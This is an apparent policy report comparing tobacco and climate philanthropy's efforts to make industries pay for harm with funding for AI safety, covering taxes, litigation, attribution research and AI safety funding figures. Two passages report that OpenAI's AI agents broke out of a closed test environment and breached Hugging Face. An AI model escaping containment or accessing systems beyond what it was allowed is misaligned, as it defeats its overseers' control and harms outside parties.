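# Tobacco and climate philanthropy as models for making AI developers pay for safety

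## Who pays for the harm an industry causes

In tobacco and climate philanthropy, private donors try to reduce the harm that two very large industries cause. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, according to the Gates Foundation's *Tobacco Control*, and burning fossil fuels heats the planet. No foundation can afford to treat all the sick or repair all the damage, so some of the largest have paid for research, advocacy and legal work meant to make the companies bear the cost or sell less of the products that cause the harm. Donors to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, face a similar choice. The risk they worry about comes mostly from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

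### Two kinds of grant

A direct grant pays for protective work itself. Global Action to End Smoking (2026), a New York nonprofit, gave the University of Chicago a grant for a project that helps people stop smoking so that more of them can donate a kidney. The nearest equivalent in climate is adaptation funding, which pays for things like sea walls and flood warnings. ClimateWorks Foundation's *Foundation Funding for Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience 2025* (2025) covers 40 foundations that fund adaptation. Health work is a growing part of this funding. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Climate and Health Funders Coalition Awards $225 Million in First Year* (2026) reports that one group of funders awarded more than $225 million in its first year.

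A cost-shifting grant pays for research, advocacy or legal work meant to make an industry reduce the harm it causes or pay for it. In 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charitable organization, committed $420 million over four years to a tobacco program of this type. The money goes to legal support, evidence for higher tobacco taxes, media campaigns and monitoring of the industry. Bloomberg has also funded a campaign by the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, to close coal-fired power plants.

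Some funders explicitly choose between supporting tobacco policy and helping people quit. The Gates Foundation has committed $498 million to tobacco control since 2008, mostly to help governments in Africa and Southeast Asia tax and restrict tobacco. It states that clinical help for people who want to quit is not a focus of its investments, and leaves that to others.

In practice the two overlap. Bloomberg's program promotes a package of policies that includes help with quitting. Bloomberg Philanthropies (2025) honored India's government, among others, for its tobacco work, and India runs a quit line that handles around 50,000 calls a month. When advocacy leads to a public quit line, taxpayers pay for it instead of the donor, and the cigarette companies pay nothing.

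### Externalities, the polluter-pays principle and pass-through

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out or buy its product. Secondhand smoke is a clear example, and the Gates Foundation attributes more than 1.6 million deaths a year to it. A smoker's own lung cancer is a less clear case, since the smoker bought the cigarettes, but insurers and taxpayers often cover part of the treatment. Nearly all of the damage from carbon dioxide falls on people other than the emitters and their customers.

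Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety fits the same pattern. A developer pays the full cost of its safety work, while the benefit spreads to everyone, including its competitors. Each company can also hold back and hope that the others will spend instead. Companies therefore do less safety work than the public would want, even if every one of them would prefer a safe outcome.

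The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to tax the harmful activity so that whoever decides how much of it to do faces the full cost. Half a century later, governments adopted a related idea, the polluter-pays principle. In its general form, it holds that whoever causes a harm or risk should bear the cost of preventing and repairing it. The first international version, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was much narrower. Under its guiding principles (OECD 1972), polluters should pay for whatever prevention and control measures the authorities decide on, but not for damage that remains once the environment is in "an acceptable state". The principle covers the full environmental cost only in what a later OECD paper calls the "broad sense".

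The 1972 text also has little to do with justice, since its stated aims are to encourage sensible use of scarce resources and to stop countries from distorting trade by subsidizing their own polluters. The cost is expected to show up in the price of the product, so customers will pay some of it.

Pass-through is the share of a charge on a company that its customers pay through higher prices. If a $1 tax on a pack of cigarettes raises the shop price by 80 cents, pass-through is 80 percent, and the sellers pay the other 20 cents.

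How much of a cigarette tax increase smokers pay depends on the rise in price and on how much of the original price was tax. In Montenegro, the cigarette tax rose by 73 percent between 2017 and 2024 while the average price rose by 24 percent, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies. If tax made up a third of the price in 2017, passing on the full increase would have added about 24 percent to the price (0.73 × 0.33 ≈ 0.24), so smokers would have paid all of it and the companies none. If tax made up half the price, passing on the full increase would have added 36.5 percent, so smokers would have paid about 66 percent of it. Inflation and other taxes make the calculation less certain.

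A tobacco tax reduces smoking by making cigarettes more expensive, so the higher price doesn't disappoint health campaigners. But smokers pay most of the money, so "making the industry pay" can be a loose description of the policy.

### Three reasons to send the industry the bill

People who want companies to pay tend to treat three separate reasons as one: it is fair for those who profit from a harm to pay for it, a company that has to pay will cause less harm, and companies have far more money than foundations do. A hypothetical factory shows that one of these reasons can apply when the others don't.

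Suppose the factory's smoke does $10 million of damage a year to the town next door. A filter would prevent all of it for $4 million a year, but the factory has no reason to buy one because the town bears the damage. The local foundation has $1 million a year, which isn't enough to buy the filter or make good the damage, so it decides to fund a campaign.

Suppose the campaign wins a yearly charge equal to the damage. The factory installs the $4 million filter rather than pay the $10 million charge. The smoke stops, so the charge has worked as an incentive, but it raises no money because there is no damage left to charge for. People who fell ill in earlier years get no compensation.

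Suppose instead that the campaign leads to a court settlement for past damage, and the factory must pay $10 million a year for 25 years, however much it pollutes from now on. The total is $250 million, more than the foundation could ever have raised. If the factory can't raise its prices, its owners pay, which seems fair. But the filter still costs $4 million and saves the factory nothing, so the smoke continues. A large settlement by itself is therefore no evidence that the harm fell, though real settlements can be better designed than this one. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, between US states and the largest cigarette makers, limited marketing as well as requiring payments.

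Or one neighbor sues over her asthma and wins $200,000. She has been treated justly, and nothing else in the town is different.

The kidney grant in Chicago is a real case of the same separation. *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026), by the watchdog Expose Tobacco, a critic of the grant's nonprofit funder, traces most of the funder's income to returns on money that Philip Morris International gave it in the past. The funder announced in 2023 that it would take no more tobacco money. On that account, the industry did, in a sense, pay for people to stop smoking. But the payment didn't raise cigarette prices or give any company a reason to sell fewer cigarettes.

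Donors sometimes have good reasons to pay even when the company responsible could easily afford to. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded by philanthropy, including a grant of about $36 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Under a strict reading of the polluter-pays principle, OpenAI would pay for Redwood's work. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended the arrangement by saying that philanthropy can move faster than government and that the labs should not be regulating themselves. His point about independence is strong, because an investigator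 who takes a company's money has a reason to go easy on it. But a public body could address that concern by collecting the money from the company and hiring the inspector itself.

### How much money each side has

Philanthropy has far less money than the tobacco industry. Bloomberg's latest commitment works out at $105 million a year, a third of it aimed at teenage vaping in the United States, and the Gates total averages a little under $30 million a year. Health Policy Watch put the industry's 2021 revenue at $786 billion (the article printed "trillion", evidently by mistake), so the industry takes in the two foundations' combined yearly spending in about an hour and a half. Other donors do not fill the gap. *It is time to become serious about closing the global resource gap* (Forrest and Taylor, 2020) puts development aid for tobacco control at just $66 million in 2019, or 0.16 percent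 of all health aid, and the NCD Alliance's *Tracking NCD funding flows* attributes about 97 percent of such aid to private and philanthropic sources. The WHO FCTC (2026), the secretariat of the international tobacco treaty, cites a World Bank estimate of $1.85 trillion for the economic cost of smoking, which is about 1.8 percent of world output and more than twice the industry's revenue.

Climate philanthropy is much better funded. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change, according to ClimateWorks Foundation's *Funding trends 2026* (2026). The Packard Foundation published figures showing that about $6 billion of that came from foundations. Health Policy Watch reported oil and gas revenue of roughly $2.1 trillion in 2021, and total giving in 2024 equals between 0.5 and 0.9 percent of that amount. Only part of the giving funds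 work to make the industry pay for the harm it causes, so the ratio overstates what campaigners have to spend on this.

The fullest count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, last updated on November 1. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are often best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
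|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's figure is a target from hiring materials it has since taken down, Astralis's comes from a job advertisement, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants.

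The $1 billion for Coefficient covers only technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to this work of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure is higher because it also counts a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. A separate $1 billion is going to global health, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Commitments also exceed what is spent in the same year, because some grants cover more than one year. Redwood's newest grant, of more than $70 million, covers two.

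Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by mid-May, according to Fortune (2026). By August it was above $65 billion, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May, which lifted its valuation to nearly $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI*, by the research firm Sacra, puts OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion in July and its valuation at $1.25 trillion.

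AI safety giving in 2026 equals a little under 2 percent of those two companies' revenue. That leaves out the revenue of Google and every other developer, but the ratio is still far better than tobacco campaigners have ever had. The gap with climate donors has narrowed too. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimated that climate donors gave about 20 times as much as AI safety donors, and on the newer figures they give roughly six to ten times as much. So the argument that only the industry has enough money is weaker for AI safety research than it was for treating smokers. It gets stronger if the money has to cover the harm from a catastrophe, or if revenue keeps growing faster than donations.

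Donations may well grow, because much of the new money is likely to come from the AI companies' own shareholders. Berger expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes. The figure comes from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at $370 billion and assumed that they give away 10 percent a year. TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinizing AI companies falls too.

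Cost-shifting grants also create a conflict of interest for donors whose fortunes are in a developer's shares, because these donors lose money if the grants succeed. To keep its policy funding independent, Coefficient by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, Manifund reports.

### Four questions for any grant

The same four questions apply to every mechanism, whether a tax, a lawsuit or a campaign against a power plant: what the grant bought, who ended up paying, how much the harm fell, and how much of that reduction would have happened anyway.

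Funders usually answer the first question in detail. Bloomberg Philanthropies, for example, reports that its tobacco program has provided legal help, tax research and campaigns in more than 110 countries. It is harder to establish who paid, for the reasons the Montenegrin tax illustrates. On harm, Bloomberg Philanthropies credits the program with saving an estimated 35.2 million lives and notes that the world smoking rate fell from 22.8 percent in 2007 to 16.4 percent in 2023.

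The fourth question, what would have happened without the grant, gets the least attention, though any formula for comparing two grants needs an answer to it. Governments adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003, two years before Bloomberg's first tobacco grant, so some of the smoking bans and tax rises that followed would surely have come without it. The same doubt applies to the program's American work. Vaping among US high school students fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 14.1 percent in 2022, while the program supported 55 state and local bans on flavored products. But the pandemic also closed schools during that period, and teenagers spent months away from the friends they would have vaped with.

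## Research and documents that tie harm to companies

Legislators who want to tax a product because of the harm it does, and regulators who want to restrict it, need evidence that the harm is real. A plaintiff in a lawsuit must also link a particular company's conduct to a particular injury. Proof that the company knew about the harm can support a claim of fraud or failure to warn, and it can raise the damages. In theory a tax doesn't depend on what companies knew, because the damage is the same either way, but proof of their knowledge can still help the case for one. Companies are usually the loudest critics of the evidence against them, and lawmakers have less reason to listen once they learn that the companies' own scientists agreed with it.

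### How researchers showed that smoking causes cancer

Lung cancer was rising fast among men in the 1940s, and few people suspected cigarettes. According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who both smoked, began their British study expecting to find that road tar and car exhaust were to blame. Their case-control study compared the past habits of people who had lung cancer with those of people who didn't. By modern methods, their 1950 results show that a smoker's risk of lung cancer was about 14 times that of someone who had never smoked. The figure was nearly 7 times in an American study by Ernest Wynder, then a medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham. Most doctors smoked too, and few of them accepted the findings.

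One good reason to doubt studies that ask people about their past smoking is that people with lung cancer may overstate how much they smoked, and healthy people may understate it. A cohort study avoids this problem by recording the habits of healthy people and then tracking their deaths. In 1952 E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society (ACS), a charity, sent out 22,000 volunteers who signed up about 188,000 men, according to Mendes, in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*. After 20 months the death rate was considerably higher among the regular cigarette smokers, and Hammond and Horn, both heavy smokers, had switched to pipes.

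*Medicine and the Public* (Berridge, 2007) reports that the Medical Research Council, a public body, started Doll and Hill's work in Britain after talks with the Ministry of Health. The council also sponsored their later cohort study of 40,000 doctors, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 8* (2020). So taxpayers paid for the British research, while in the United States a charity supplied the scientists and volunteers.

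Charities also pushed the American government to review the evidence. In June 1961 the ACS and three other health organizations wrote to President Kennedy to ask for a national commission on smoking, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Luther Terry, the surgeon general (the government's chief public health official), let both those organizations and the tobacco industry's lobbying arm nominate members, but accepted only candidates who had taken no previous stand on tobacco.

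The committee's January 1964 report combined seven cohort studies and put smokers' death rate from lung cancer at 10.8 times that of nonsmokers, with individual studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee excluded two studies in which the American Tobacco Company had compared its workers with the general population. People well enough to work tend to be healthier than average, and the company hadn't recorded which of its workers smoked.

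The ACS deserves a good part of the credit for this result, since more than half of the 1,123,000 men in the seven studies came from its two cohorts, according to Mendes. But the British research would have gone ahead without it, and the US Public Health Service had accepted in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, four years before the charities wrote their letter. The donations probably made the official verdict faster and firmer. The share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968, though those dates are too far apart to isolate the effect of the 1964 report. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965.

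None of this made a cigarette company pay for a smoker's illness. The first personal injury suit dates from 1954, and for more than 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*.

### The leaked box and the public archive

On May 12, 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received about 4,000 pages of secret tobacco industry papers from someone using the name "Mr. Butts". According to *Tobacco documents* (Glantz, 2021), the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson tried to counter the leak by releasing a similar number of pages, but these filled gaps in the first set and made the story worse. The company also sued to remove the papers from the university's library and lost.

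Lawyers soon obtained far more through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. Minnesota's attorney general insisted that the companies' settlement with the state make millions of those pages public. The Master Settlement Agreement then required companies to post documents online but allowed them to take the documents down in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*. A federal court order kept the companies' document sites open until September 2021. By then UCSF's own collection had grown to 15 million documents, with more than 92 million pages, and Glantz counted 1,033 papers, news stories, government reports and books that drew on it.

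The American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, supported the archive with a $15 million grant. Its money comes from the Master Settlement Agreement, so the cigarette companies indirectly paid to publish their own internal documents. They paid more directly under a later court order, which required $6.25 million to improve public access, according to UCSF (2011).

British American Tobacco's papers were harder to get. The settlement let the company keep them offline in a depository in Guildford, England, where visitors struggled to search or copy them. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, gave £1 million to copy the collection, and the Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute, which another tobacco settlement created, gave $1 million, according to the UCSF Library. The project put more than 1.6 million documents online.

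A leaker and government lawyers obtained most of the evidence. Donors funded the work that made the papers easy to search and kept them available after the court order ended. This made a large difference to researchers in other countries who couldn't afford a trip to Minnesota or Guildford.

Courts also used the documents in later cases. In 2006 a federal court relied on papers from the state lawsuits when it ruled that the companies had broken the racketeering law (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022, *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*). The judge identified 145 acts of racketeering.

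Evidence of bad conduct can also lead to punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a Los Angeles jury tried to charge the company for all the Californians made ill by tobacco who hadn't sued. The jury reasoned that only one in 28,000 ever sues, so it multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered the company to pay $28 billion. A judge later cut that to $28 million.

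### What Exxon knew, and who produced the carbon

Climate campaigners set out to learn from the tobacco campaign. In 2012, two nonprofits, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Climate Accountability Institute, brought together scientists and lawyers from both fields for a workshop in California on its lessons. Government-funded science had already established that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but the campaigners still needed to know what fossil fuel companies had known and how much of the warming each company had caused.

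The Rockefeller Family Fund and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, charities whose wealth goes back to Exxon's forerunner Standard Oil, helped pay for work on the first of these gaps. They supported reporters at Columbia University's journalism school and the news site InsideClimate News. In 2015 both teams reported that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s, years before the company publicly cast doubt on it. Exxon accused the reporters of cherry-picking its records. The Family Fund also helped pay for a 2017 study by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard, who found the same contrast between Exxon's internal papers and its advertising.

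The Columbia reporters found much of their material in archives already open to researchers, so the grants mostly paid for people to read it. Someone else might have read it eventually. Two teams reached the story separately, which suggests this, but it isn't strong evidence because both had Rockefeller money.

Richard Heede, a geographer, built the Carbon Majors database to work out who had produced the carbon. It grew out of an inventory of ExxonMobil's emissions that he compiled for campaigners in 2003. Heede (2024) recalls in *The Arc of the Carbon Majors Work Bends Toward Fossil Fuel Company* that the Climate Justice Programme and Greenpeace International paid for the wider project from 2005, and that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was another early supporter. Heede collected annual reports and regulatory filings going back as far as 1854 and multiplied each company's output of coal,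 oil and gas by standard emission factors. The totals include emissions from customers who burned the fuel. His results, published in 2013, traced 63 percent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane since 1751 to 90 producers.

Heede's research cost little, and lawyers, investigators in the Philippines and many climate scientists have used its data. But Heede said in 2024 that the work had "not yet" made the industry accountable for climate damage.

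### From one company's emissions to a dollar figure

Tying harm to a company takes attribution, meaning evidence that assigns a measured share of the harm to a particular company or product. Emissions data alone don't provide this. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) attempts to trace every step from emissions to economic harm for extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, by estimating what the world economy would have looked like without one company's emissions.

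To estimate how much warming a company caused, researchers start with its yearly carbon dioxide and methane emissions from Carbon Majors. Chevron's carbon dioxide alone came to 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020. The researchers run a simple climate model on the whole world's emissions 1,001 times with different plausible settings, then repeat the runs without Chevron's emissions. The difference between the two sets of results is the warming due to Chevron, about 0.025°C in 2020, out of a little over 1°C in total.

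A global average is a poor measure of the heat in any one place, so Callahan and Mankin next convert it into local heat. They use 80 runs of much more detailed climate models to estimate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each state or province for every degree of global warming. They then multiply that number by the company's share of the warming. ExxonMobil, for example, made those five days about 0.036°C hotter on average.

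The last step turns heat into money. From economic records for 1979 to 2016, the two researchers estimated how growth in a region changes when its five hottest days get one degree hotter:

effect on growth = β₁ + β₂ × T

Here T is the region's average annual temperature, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted to the records. The effect is close to zero where T is about 14°C and gets worse as T rises. In the tropics, one extra degree cuts growth by more than a percentage point that year. Much of the loss is recovered as farmers resow crops and people return to work, so the method allows for a recovery over the next two or three years. The damage attributed to the company is the difference between losses with and without its emissions.

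| Company | Estimated heat losses, 1991–2020 ($ trillion) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

The 111 companies in the study together account for $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The ranges come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with different randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers. They are wide, but even the 99 percent range for each of these five companies is entirely above zero.

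Estimates for single heat waves are much less certain, which is a problem for the many lawsuits about a single disaster. Callahan and Mankin estimate Chevron's share of the losses from the 2010 Russian heat wave at $2.8 billion, with a range from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. For the 2012 heat wave in the United States, they estimate $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion.

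The amount a company would owe also depends on when the counting starts, and science can't settle which date is fair. Research on what Exxon knew matters here because it dates Exxon's first known accurate projection of warming to 1977. A company responsible for 5 percent of all emissions since 1850 would owe $4.2 trillion. It would owe $3.3 trillion for 5 percent of emissions since 1977 and $2.5 trillion for 5 percent since 1990.

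Critics object that the calculations leave out the benefits of fossil fuels. An opinion article from RealClearWire (2025) argues that these benefits far exceed the damage, and that the method relies on imaginary worlds. Callahan and Mankin reply that customers have already paid the companies for the benefits. This is a good answer for the buyers, but a less complete one for a farmer in a hot country who lost income to the heat but also gained from cheap fertilizer and transport. Any claim about cause, though, needs some comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the climate model reproduces the observed warming well. The economic step is less reliable because many poor regions have no continuous income records, so the researchers estimated their incomes from national figures and satellite images of lights at night.

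A harder problem is that the method holds the oil market constant, when other companies would have sold more oil if Chevron had pumped none. If, hypothetically, rivals had replaced three quarters of Chevron's emissions, the difference Chevron made would be closer to $500 billion than $2 trillion. Whether the producer should answer for all of the carbon is also debatable, since drivers and power companies burned the fuel. Heede himself, in later work with Marco Grasso, assigned a third of the responsibility to producers and split the rest between consumers and policymakers. On that basis, Chevron's share of the $2 trillion would be about $660 billion.

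The estimate also omits damage that would raise it. The climate scientist Michael Mann told Borenstein of the Associated Press that the totals are probably a vast underestimate, since heat is only one kind of climate damage. Flood victims, such as those hit by Hurricane Helene, can't readily use the method as it stands, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025).

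The National Science Foundation and Dartmouth College paid for the study. The Rockefeller Center thanked in its acknowledgments is part of Dartmouth and separate from the family's foundations. Climate donors contributed mainly by funding the emissions data years earlier. No court has yet awarded damages based on such numbers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that no climate case anywhere had produced liability damages by May 2025. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard oil companies' attempt to stop one case from reaching trial (Center for Climate Integrity, *Supreme Court justices question Big Oil’s bid to escape climate deception lawsuits*, 2026).

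### The evidence on AI developers

AI developers have publicly acknowledged the danger of AI, so it would be easy to show that they knew of it in general. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with funding from Coefficient Giving, organized the statement. Developers also publish risk assessments of their own models.

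This openness partly protects AI developers, since it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger that its chief executive discusses in public. A court would probably care more about what the staff knew about a particular model when they released it. The company chooses how much of that to disclose in its published assessments.

Evidence of harm is thinner. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing harm or nearly causing it. It began at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded and helped to fund, and a separate nonprofit now runs it. The database contains only cases, with no comparison group like the one Doll and Hill used. It can show that some kind of failure keeps happening, but not how often, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported or how many similar systems worked properly.

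Governments can demand better records. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose work taxpayers fund. But the law exempts the reports from public records requests and provides only for anonymized summaries, so outside researchers can't study them as they studied the tobacco papers.

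It can be simple to tie one incident to one company, as it was when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. It is harder to divide responsibility for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Callahan and Mankin could measure a company's share of climate damage because they had records of emissions, temperatures and incomes, but there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the equivalent of β₁ and β₂. Developers' contributions also don't add up like tonnes of carbon, since a disaster might come from a single model, and then every other company's share would arguably be zero. Researchers can estimate the chance of a disaster, but that estimate doesn't measure each company's share of the harm.

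Donors can do more to help bring out evidence from inside companies. The tobacco archive began with one leaker, but AI employees have had good reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Future Perfect, a section of *Vox* partly funded by philanthropic grants, reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI later dropped the threat. A month after the report, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. The Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig gave them free legal help.

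SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistleblowers in 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, lets insiders ask outside experts technical questions without revealing confidential information. Legal rights are of limited use to employees who can't afford to enforce them against a trillion-dollar company. Paying for a whistleblower's lawyer and a safe place to keep the documents would cost very little compared with what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

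## Tobacco taxes, smoking laws and fees on manufacturers

Even with evidence that cigarettes kill, it takes a legislature to raise their price through taxes or ban smoking in restaurants, usually against the wishes of an industry with experienced lobbyists. Between 1991 and 2009 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health foundation, spent nearly $700 million on tobacco, much of it on campaigns for higher taxes and smoking bans. Bloomberg's program later used the same approach in poorer countries.

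### The Robert Wood Johnson campaigns

Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reviews the Johnson grants program by program. The grants began in 1992 with $5 million for research on which policies work. One grantee, the economist Frank Chaloupka, showed that higher prices reduce smoking among teenagers and young adults, and campaigners for tobacco taxes have used that finding ever since. Another, John Slade, searched patents and industry papers for evidence that nicotine fits the legal definition of a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited his work in 1996 when it first tried to regulate tobacco.

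The largest program, SmokeLess States, paid for campaign coalitions in nearly every state between 1993 and 2004. Accounts of its cost range from $88 million to $104 million. Local branches of groups such as the American Cancer Society often housed the coalitions. The foundation could not pay for lobbying, so the coalitions had to raise matching money elsewhere for it. By the end, 35 of the states had raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack, and seven had banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars. Eight coalitions also defeated state bills that would have stopped towns from passing stricter rules.

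In 1996 the foundation provided $20 million to create what is now the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national group meant to counter the industry's lobbying arm, and it added $50 million in 1999. Only about 18 percent of the foundation's tobacco-related funding went to work on treatment for people trying to quit.

Chaloupka, Levy and Huang (2011), in *The Impact of Tax and Smoke-Free Air Policy Changes*, report that the federal cigarette tax rose from 16 cents a pack in 1990 to just over $1 in 2009. Average state taxes more than quadrupled, and the inflation-adjusted price of cigarettes rose by more than 125 percent. They then used a simulation model called SimSmoke to estimate how many people would have smoked without the policy changes made since 1993.

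| Policy changes, 1993 to mid-2009 | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 | Deaths averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State smoke-free laws | 1.7 million | 19,000 | 674,000 |
| State and federal tax increases | 2.4 million | 17,000 | 894,000 |
| Both, plus price rises after the Master Settlement Agreement | 5.3 million | 60,000 | 2.1 million |

Few of the averted deaths occur before 2010 because smoking takes decades to kill. About a quarter of the reduction in smokers comes from the settlement, because the companies raised prices to cover its cost, which worked like a tax.

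It is much harder to say how much of this the foundation caused. One difficulty is that Chaloupka was one of its grantees, but a bigger one is that the model takes the laws as given and doesn't show who got them passed. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) concedes that nobody can fairly credit a share of the results to the foundation or any other funder. The evaluators the foundation hired found no link between coalition grants and particular state laws, though sustained funding was associated with more laws overall.

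Much of the progress against smoking would have happened without the foundation's grants. American cigarette consumption per person fell by half between 1960 and 2000, and most of that period came before the foundation's first tobacco grant. More than 500 municipalities had passed laws to protect nonsmokers by 1992, before the first coalition received any money, according to Bridgespan (2017). The federal government also ran its own program of state campaigns, called ASSIST, in the 1990s. *Study Shows Strong Tobacco Control Programs and Policies Can Lower Smoking Rates* notes that the Johnson grants made ASSIST harder to evaluate, because by 1994 the foundation was paying for similar work in other states. Funding almost every state was probably good strategy, but it left few unfunded states for comparison.

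The evaluators also calculated that the foundation spent $29 for each year of life saved, but this credits the foundation with the entire benefit of all the policy changes. If it deserved a tenth of the credit, the cost would be $290 per year of life saved, which is still very cheap.

Some of the gains were fragile. Adult smoking stopped falling between 2004 and 2009, as the foundation wound down its program, and many local coalitions faded once the grants ended. The laws stayed in force, but inflation slowly reduces the real value of a cigarette tax set in cents per pack.

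### Bloomberg, Gates and the MPOWER measures

Bloomberg committed $1.58 billion to tobacco control between 2005 and 2023. The main program, the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use, promotes six measures that the World Health Organization (WHO) grouped under the name MPOWER in 2008. The WHO scores each country on each measure. *Global smoking-related deaths averted due to MPOWER policies* (Lyle and Hendrie, 2024) counts the countries that reached the top score between 2007 and 2020 and kept it, and estimates how many deaths each measure will avert.

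| Measure | What the top score requires | Countries | Share of deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor tobacco use | Regular national surveys | not counted | not modeled |
| Protect people from smoke | Smoking bans in all indoor public places and workplaces | 53 | 17% |
| Offer help to quit | A quit line, with some treatment costs covered | 20 | 6% |
| Warn about the dangers | Large pack warnings with all the recommended features | 89 | 53% |
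| Enforce advertising bans | A ban on all direct and indirect advertising | 45 | 15% |
| Raise taxes | Taxes of at least 75% of the retail price | 26 | 10% |

Cigarette companies, not taxpayers, pay to print the pack warnings, which makes that measure attractive to governments with little money.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and Vital Strategies, a public health nonprofit, jointly run the Initiative's grants. The Tobacco Control Grants Program holds two rounds a year. One is open to applicants from any low- or middle-income country, who must identify a gap in national policy, and the other is for ten priority countries. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Bloomberg Initiative Marks Milestone in Global Fight Against Tobacco* (2013), the Initiative had awarded 500 grants worth $100 million by April 2013, or about $200,000 each.

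A grant of this type pays for lawyers to help health ministries draft a bill, economists to estimate what a tax would raise, and local groups to lobby as far as their country's law allows. For example, a grant that GiveWell recommended in 2021 provided $15 million over three years for alcohol policy work led by Vital Strategies, mainly in four countries. The budget included $2.7 million for staff placed inside government agencies, $2.7 million for local research and advocacy groups, and $1 million for communication campaigns. Even with that help, the grantees thought three years was too short to get a new tax passed.

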